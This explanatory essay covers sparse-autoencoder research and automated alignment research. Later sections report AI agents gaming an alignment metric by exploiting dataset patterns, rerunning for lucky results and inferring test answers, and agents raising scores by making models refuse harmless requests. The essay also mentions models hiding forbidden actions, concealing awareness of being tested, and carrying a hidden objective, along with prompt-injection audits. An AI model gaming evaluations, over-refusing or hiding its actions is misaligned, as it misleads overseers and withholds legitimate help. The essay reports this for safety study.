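In spring 2024, scaling SAEs to larger models was one of the two main goals of DeepMind's interpretability team. A year later, Smith and colleagues announced they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". They called their own probing results disheartening, but not enough on their own to justify the change. Other groups had recently found that SAEs did worse than simpler methods at removing dangerous knowledge from models, steering their behaviour and detecting deception. The few successes with clear comparisons mostly involved narrow tasks and simple concepts, such as recognising a type of search pattern used by programmers.

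They suspected that the field had over-invested in SAEs. Putting so much effort into SAEs made most sense if they might transform the rest of interpretability, and in that case it should have been easier to find tasks where they outperformed other methods. They still thought SAEs were worth having, but advised researchers to spend much less effort on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and more on understanding why SAEs fail at practical tasks.

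In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a wider change at DeepMind, from the ambitious goal of reverse-engineering models to working directly on problems that matter for developing advanced AI safely.

The decision seems sound on the evidence the team had. Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, and linear probes, which take much less, worked better for known concepts with labelled examples. The probes did so well that Smith and colleagues recommended them for monitoring the most advanced models.

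### Falling error and missing concepts

The shape of some concepts may partly explain why an SAE could improve steadily at copying activations without becoming more useful. An SAE works best when a concept is a single direction that is either present or absent, but some concepts vary along a curve. For example, language models can arrange the days of the week in a circle, which an SAE can approximate only by placing latents at points around it. Each extra latent reduces the error a little without adding a new concept.

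Michaud, Gorton and McGrath analysed this in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Scaling in the Presence of Feature Manifolds* (September 2025). In their model, concepts become rarer down a ranked list, so that the frequency of the i-th concept is proportional to i^−(1+α). If an SAE gives a concept n latents, the error left on it is proportional to n^−β. The SAE divides its N latents among the concepts in whatever way makes the total error smallest. There are two main outcomes:

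| Case | Total error falls as | Number of concepts found grows as |
|---|---|---|
| β greater than α | N^−α | N |
| β less than α | N^−β | N^((1+β)/(1+α)) |

In the second case, extra latents for common concepts keep reducing the error, so training keeps assigning latents to those concepts. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, using 100 times as many latents cuts the error by about 68% but increases the number of concepts represented only 18-fold. The error curve is a straight line on a log-log plot in both cases, so its straightness can't be used to tell which one applies.

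Michaud and colleagues did not settle whether real sparse autoencoders are in the bad case, where extra latents go to common concepts instead of new ones. Anthropic's larger dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet did contain new concepts, so common ones can't have absorbed all the extra latents. But some of those latents may have gone to tracing the curves that represent common concepts, and nobody could tell from the loss how many.

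Limiting the number of active latents can also push an SAE to merge separate concepts into one latent. Suppose an SAE may use only one latent per token. Half of the tokens involve only the concept "dog", and the other half involve both "dog" and "leash". Each concept is a direction of length 1, and the two directions are at right angles. An SAE with one latent for each concept reconstructs the first half perfectly but has to leave out one concept in the second half, so its average squared error is 0.5. Replacing the "leash" latent with one for "dog with a leash" reduces the error to zero, even though the SAE then has no latent for "leash" alone.

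Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed in *Sparse but Wrong* (August 2025) that SAEs do mix correlated concepts in this way when too few latents can be active, and that allowing too many also leads to mixing. They proposed a way to find the right number, and the number it found coincided with the best results on sparse probing. They concluded that most commonly used SAEs allow too few. This fits Kantamneni's finding that probes improved with more active latents. The paper's results also raise a doubt about curves that hold the number fixed (at 32, for example) while the SAE grows, because a larger SAE has room for more combinations like the dog with a leash.

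### A control with random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) argues that several interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing. It compares this problem to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The salmon result came from a statistical error common at the time.

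One of their examples is *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (January 2025), in which Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with random parameters. In many settings, these SAEs scored about as well as SAEs for trained models, both on reconstruction and on automated tests in which a language model explains what each latent responds to.

This can happen because text is highly structured, and a random network preserves some of that structure. If the same word tends to produce similar activations, a latent can respond to that word and receive a good explanation, even though the network has learned no concepts. SAEs on trained models may still find more than this. When Anthropic changed latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model's behaviour changed to match their apparent meaning, which is much stronger evidence that an SAE has found something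 the model learned. A good score on reconstruction or automated explanation can't establish that by itself. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every such finding against an explicit alternative, and a random network is an obvious one.

Smith and colleagues noticed another weakness in explanation scores. Researchers usually average them over all latents equally, however often each one is active. In a hypothetical SAE with 131,072 latents, 4,000 might be uninterpretable but account for nearly all of the reconstruction, while each of the others responds to one particular pair of words. About 97% of the latents would be easy to explain, but the SAE would be almost useless for understanding the model. Smith and colleagues suggested weighting each latent's score by how often it is active.

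They also changed the training penalty to discourage latents that are active on a large share of tokens, since many of these latents seemed uninterpretable. Reconstruction got slightly worse, but the weighted explanation scores stayed the same or improved. A team that judged SAEs by reconstruction error alone would have rejected the change.

### The part that the SAE leaves out

The floor in OpenAI's law could matter unless it is only noise, because even a small error can mean that an SAE misses many features. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, warned that an SAE might capture only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, and still raise the model's prediction loss by only a small fraction of a unit.

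*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), by Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, studied the leftover error. A linear formula applied to the original activation predicted about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its size, so the error was not pure noise. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same passages as smaller ones.

The half that the formula could not predict seemed different in kind. It contained fewer concepts that an SAE had yet to learn, and new SAEs trained on it did worse. Yet it caused its full share of the damage when the researchers put the SAE's reconstruction back into the model, so it was not harmless noise. Better methods of choosing which latents to activate reduced it only very slightly.

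This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make SAEs reliable by making them bigger. If errors fell at random, a larger SAE or a second one might capture what the first had missed, but if errors are concentrated in the same passages, a monitor would have the same blind spots after each increase in size.

### Was probing a fair test?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected to DeepMind's interpretation in the comments under its post. He argued that a probe restricted to a few latents might not generalise much better than an ordinary one, even if the SAE split activations perfectly into human concepts with nothing missing. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers do better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, and they might not, however good the SAE is.

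A commenter on Kantamneni and Engels's post made a similar case in more detail. The study used the same layer of the model for every task, and the model might not represent a given property as a single direction at that layer, or at any layer. Other properties might consist of too many small concepts for a probe with 16 latents to capture. An ordinary probe can still do reasonably well in either case by combining many weak signals. One reply agreed that testing more layers would be fairer but doubted it would make a big difference.

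These are good objections to the sparse probes, but they don't apply to DeepMind's probe on the full reconstruction. That probe could use any number of directions and still lost accuracy on unfamiliar prompts, so the reconstruction was missing information that a complete decomposition would have kept.

A member of DeepMind's team replied that the size of the gap worried him. He would have been content if SAEs had come close, but a large gap suggested that they had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a real concept in the model or because the SAEs were bad. He added that many results together had changed his view, including known flaws in SAEs such as missing concepts.

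Marks also thought that SAEs were not solely to blame. He would not count a linear probe as interpretability if someone uses it only as a classifier, without studying the direction it finds. On this view, a win for such a probe counts against interpretability as a whole for that task, rather than against SAEs in particular, which is hardly more encouraging for someone deciding what to fund.

He hoped sparse autoencoders would help where developers can't get labelled data that isolates the thing they care about. His example was a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies but relies partly on gender. In earlier work, Marks and colleagues had looked through the relevant latents, judged which ones concerned gender, and removed them, without needing data in which gender and profession were uncorrelated. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, so the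 task had been easier than it looked. Another commenter doubted that the situation would arise much in practice if developers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability, and neither side had a realistic case that would settle the disagreement.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

SAEs have a better practical record at revealing something unexpected, which is hard to do with a linear probe because someone has to specify the concept in advance.

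An SAE helped DeepMind's team find flaws in its data during its own negative study. In an early version of the data, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The researchers fixed this and similar flaws before running the comparison, and thought they might never have noticed them without the SAE unless they had read the data. The fixes also helped the linear probe, so the published comparison slightly understates what SAEs contributed.

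Kantamneni and colleagues found two similar cases. In a dataset of human and AI writing, a latent for punctuation led them to discover that the AI texts usually ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. In CoLA, a well-known test of grammar, a latent for ungrammatical text repeatedly conflicted with the official labels, often because the labels were wrong. In a sample of 1,000 labels, 25% were wrong according to a majority vote of three language models. On the mislabelled sentences, this latent alone was more accurate than a probe with 128 latents, which was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. The probes had presumably learned some of the mistakes in their training labels.

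In both cases, the researchers later made the same discovery with an ordinary probe. In CoLA, logistic regression also marked mislabelled sentences as ungrammatical. For the human and AI writing, they ran the probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. They tried this only after the SAE had revealed the pattern, when Nanda suggested it as a check. They suspected that the method would fail if the accidental pattern were only the second or third most important one. SAEs made such discoveries quicker and easier, which is a real benefit but a smaller one than making them possible.

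The example closest to safety work is an auditing exercise that Anthropic published in March 2025. Its researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using methods that included SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and analysis of the training data. But Marks, who helped run the exercise, noted afterwards that searching the training data by meaning was also a good method, so the exercise was weaker evidence for SAEs than it had first appeared.

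Even the critics largely agreed on this use. One of DeepMind's researchers compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which group data in helpful ways without finding a uniquely correct grouping. Marks said he had already been treating SAEs that way. He accepted that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of everything in a model had good reason to change their minds.

### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

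Anthropic continued its SAE research after DeepMind cut back. In June 2026, it published early work on SAEs that average activations over a whole turn of a conversation. By then it also had natural language autoencoders, which use ordinary text instead of a list of latents (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). One copy of a language model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Reinforcement learning trains both to reduce the reconstruction error.

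Training still targeted reconstruction and did not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers tested separately whether the descriptions were useful. In three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative during training. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the team corroborated these findings with other methods. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the new tool did better than the baselines.

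Some researchers were also questioning the original reason for SAEs, which was that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that the best-known evidence for this came from fixable faults in an early image model and from weak tools. He reports that with ordinary improvements to the network's design, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret. If the same holds for language models, as he believes it mostly does, researchers could study neurons directly and would need SAEs much less. He calls this a working hypothesis.

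*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its focus over the preceding year. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, and had scaled up SAEs in 2024 for that purpose. It now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and tracing its causes.

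Lindsey's reasons are mostly practical. Developers have relied on reading what models write as they reason, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

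The tools' track record also mattered. Researchers have found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but translating activations into text is working well enough that Anthropic runs monitors based on it in production. Lindsey cautions that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

Practical needs and results drove this change, rather than a new scaling law or the failure of an old one. DeepMind had moved away from SAEs after they did worse, on a task it cared about, than a method that needed less compute. Anthropic had urgent work that needed interpretability, and a newer tool was already helping with it.

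## April 2026 onward: AI agents optimise the recovery score directly

For two years, researchers had used the recovery score (PGR) to compare methods that people had devised. In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Jan Leike, formerly of OpenAI. In this study, AI agents invented the methods themselves and tried to maximise the score. The paper reports that nine agents reached 0.97, just below the strong ceiling of 1.

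Reward-model experiments in 2022 showed that a score's flaws matter more once something is optimising it, so the results on measures the agents weren't optimising are more informative.

### Nine agents and two small models

Each agent was a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 with its own workspace. The agents shared findings on a forum, stored their code where the others could reuse it, and sent their predictions to a server that returned a PGR. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has eight times as many parameters. The researchers chose this pair partly because each training run took less than two hours.

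The student had to judge which of two chat replies was better. This resembles the reward-modelling task on which OpenAI's students had usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. The training examples came from the public datasets HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The test set combined new examples from the same source with out-of-distribution examples (ones unlike the training data) from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

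Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days. This took 800 hours of agent time in total and cost about $18,000.

### A curve with research time on its horizontal axis

Wen and colleagues plotted PGR against the agents' cumulative hours of work. The main line shows the best score so far, so it can never fall, and it would rise even if the agents only repeated old experiments and sometimes got lucky. The two models stayed the same throughout, so the curve shows how quickly a search raised the score on one dataset, but not whether weak supervision gets easier as models grow, which was the hopeful reading of OpenAI's curves.

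The recovery score depended on how people set up the search. The researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight of some training examples. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, and Anthropic reports that their score was almost three times the human baseline but still below 0.7. In earlier trials, agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow.

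One of the simple methods trained the student on the examples the supervisor was most confident about, then on all of them, and scored 0.68. A more elaborate method scored 0.93, partly by averaging the predictions of 16 trained copies of the student. Averaging usually improves accuracy by itself, so unless the researchers also averaged copies for the strong ceiling, some of that 0.93 may come from averaging rather than from learning better from weak supervision.

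### Gains from the datasets and the scoring system

The agents also raised the score without solving the problem. Some found patterns in the data that pointed to the right answers without the supervisor's labels or the student's own knowledge. Others selected lucky training runs, or used the scores the server returned to work out test answers. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and agents found new ones after each fix. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

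Such gains were hard to check for. Out-of-distribution tests are the usual way to expose a shortcut, but on mathematics and code, some methods that exploited patterns in the data also passed those tests, presumably because the new questions had the same patterns. The agents could also submit unlimited predictions, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge made the test set essentially a validation set, the kind researchers use to choose between methods. The 0.97 is therefore probably somewhat too high, even if none of the methods behind it used a shortcut.

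### Transfer to mathematics and code

For a better test, the researchers applied two of the best methods from the chat task to tasks the agents had not been optimising. These tasks involved judging whether solutions to maths and programming problems were correct. The researchers let themselves tune settings but not change the methods.

The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline for code. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its supervisor on code. The runner-up relied heavily on the student's judgements before any training, which were much weaker for code.

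These are real gains on new tasks, and the 0.94 is hard to dismiss as a quirk of the chat data. But both tasks used the same two small models.

### The attempt on Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, again using data about which replies people found more helpful. The result improved by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. That figure is not a PGR, so it can't be compared directly with 0.97.

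Anthropic's two accounts differ on which method it tested. The announcement says it was the agents' "most effective method", and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeated this. In the more detailed technical post, Wen and colleagues say it was a method based on expectation-maximisation (EM), which had scored 0.78 on the small models. If the technical post is right, the test didn't use the method that scored 0.97.

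The EM method treats the supervisor's labels as evidence of varying reliability:

1. It asks the untrained strong model which reply is better, using several prompts and both orders of the replies.
2. It estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on examples of each kind.
3. It combines the two using Bayes' rule and trains the student on the resulting probabilities.
4. It uses the trained student's predictions to improve the estimates, then repeats the process.

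Suppose the supervisor prefers reply B and is right 60% of the time on such examples, while the strong model gives reply A an 80% chance of being better. The combined probability for A is

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73

so the method overrules the supervisor. If the strong model had given A only a 55% chance, the result would be about 0.45, and the supervisor's choice would stand.

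Something like the second case seems to have happened with Sonnet 4. Its preferences between the replies were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit what the model knew, because they only made it choose between A and B in a single token. Letting the model reason before choosing might have produced stronger preferences. Anthropic adds that it tested only one idea.

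This is a fair reply, and one failed attempt is weak evidence about the other methods. But the researchers also concluded that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data they were developed on. The runner-up failed on code for a similar reason, so this looks like more than bad luck.

### Who judges what the score means

Wen and colleagues concluded that automated research is already practical when a problem has a measurable outcome, and that the main bottleneck will move from thinking of ideas to designing good tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes designing those tests as the hard part. It cites the April study as an example of agents optimising an alignment metric while people still have to judge whether the gains carry over to anything else.

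Deploying a powerful system and waiting for harm isn't a safe way to find out whether it is aligned, so people have to infer alignment from proxies. Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgement about such inferences is unreliable, and that agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes reviewers are least likely to notice. Several reassuring results can also share a flaw, and together they then deserve much less confidence than they seem to. These problems can arise even if no agent sabotages the research.

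### Ten failures with their own tests

In August 2026, another group that included Anthropic researchers had agents work on problems closer to those of deployed models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten such problems, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 devised methods for training an open model with between 2 and 7 billion parameters. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

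The agents optimised several benchmarks at once, usually three to five. For each benchmark, the researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score)

This resembles PGR, but it measures the gap to a perfect score instead of to the strong ceiling, so a badly trained ceiling model can't inflate the result. The agents' target was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 80%, 50% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 34%, compared with an ordinary average of 47%. A method that closed none of the gap on one benchmark would score zero overall.

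The design also closed some of April's loopholes. Agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test questions. A monitor read their code before it ran, and the researchers rejected methods that significantly reduced scores on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. A later check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), none of which became a reported result. In most of these, agents reran an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance.

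The agents' best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. They beat every proposal from 28 experienced safety researchers. But the researchers had at most eight hours per idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

### What transferred in August

The researchers hid one benchmark per failure from the agents, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. They also used Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents scenarios and talks to the model over several turns to provoke bad behaviour. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer, the chosen method reduced the deception score from 7.5 to 5.7 in three-turn audits, and the score for obeying instructions hidden in data (prompt injection) from 8.7 to 2.1.

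Finally, Chen and colleagues applied each method to a larger model. For deception, they moved from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B, which is 4.5 times the size, and the gains on the hidden benchmark and in the audits persisted. For the other failures, the larger models were 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals, and the results were similar. Four of the larger models came from a different family, which makes it less likely that the methods depended on one model's quirks. None of the larger models had more than 14 billion parameters.

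An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, contains two experiments that show how much this breadth of testing matters. In the first, agents working on prompt injection optimised a single benchmark. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on one of the usual targets, and it did worse than the untrained model on another (−11.9%). It closed 69.4% on the benchmark that normally served as the hidden test, so someone who had checked only that benchmark would have thought the method general.

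The second experiment asked whether a higher benchmark score means a safer model in the audits. The researchers audited methods from different points in the agents' rankings:

| Method's place in the ranking | Deception in audits | Prompt injection in audits |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

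Nearly all the improvement came in the lower half of the ranking. From the middle to the top, benchmark scores kept rising but the models became little or no safer in the audits. The lowest-ranked deception method was significantly worse than no training, despite a positive benchmark score. Chen and colleagues offer three possible explanations: there may have been nothing more to gain from the benchmarks, the small models may have been close to their limit, or the gains may have been slowing rather than stopping. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to decide between these explanations.

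A plot of PGR against research hours lacks this comparison. The April agents' score also kept rising, but nobody had a second measure to show whether the last part of the rise reflected real improvement.

### Larger models and a second production test

Chen and colleagues also ran agents for a week on each of two much larger open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. This time the agents optimised the audit score itself, across ten types of harm. The average score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger one. The agents achieved higher benchmark-style scores mostly by making the models refuse harmless requests. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring method achieved 48% on the combined measure of improvement, compared with 21.6% for the best method that passed the researchers' check for needless refusals.

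Anthropic's second production-scale test went better than the one on Sonnet 4. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the agent had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Its best solution used about 2,400 training examples, and Anthropic calls it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure.

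That comparison favours the agent, because the agent was optimising the audit score used to compare the two models. Anthropic's production training also covers a wider range of failures than the ten in the study. The agent developed its solution directly on the large model, so the test avoided the step that failed in April, when researchers moved a method from small models to Sonnet 4.

The August results are still better evidence of safety value than a PGR of 0.97, because they concern behaviour that developers want to prevent and include tests the agents weren't optimising for. But the warning about shared flaws applies here too. Claude models devised the methods and checked the code, and in the ranking experiment one also conducted and graded the audits, so a blind spot they share could have gone undetected at every stage. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs a benchmark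 or an audit for each failure, and that they did not test whether the improvements last after extensive further training on other tasks.
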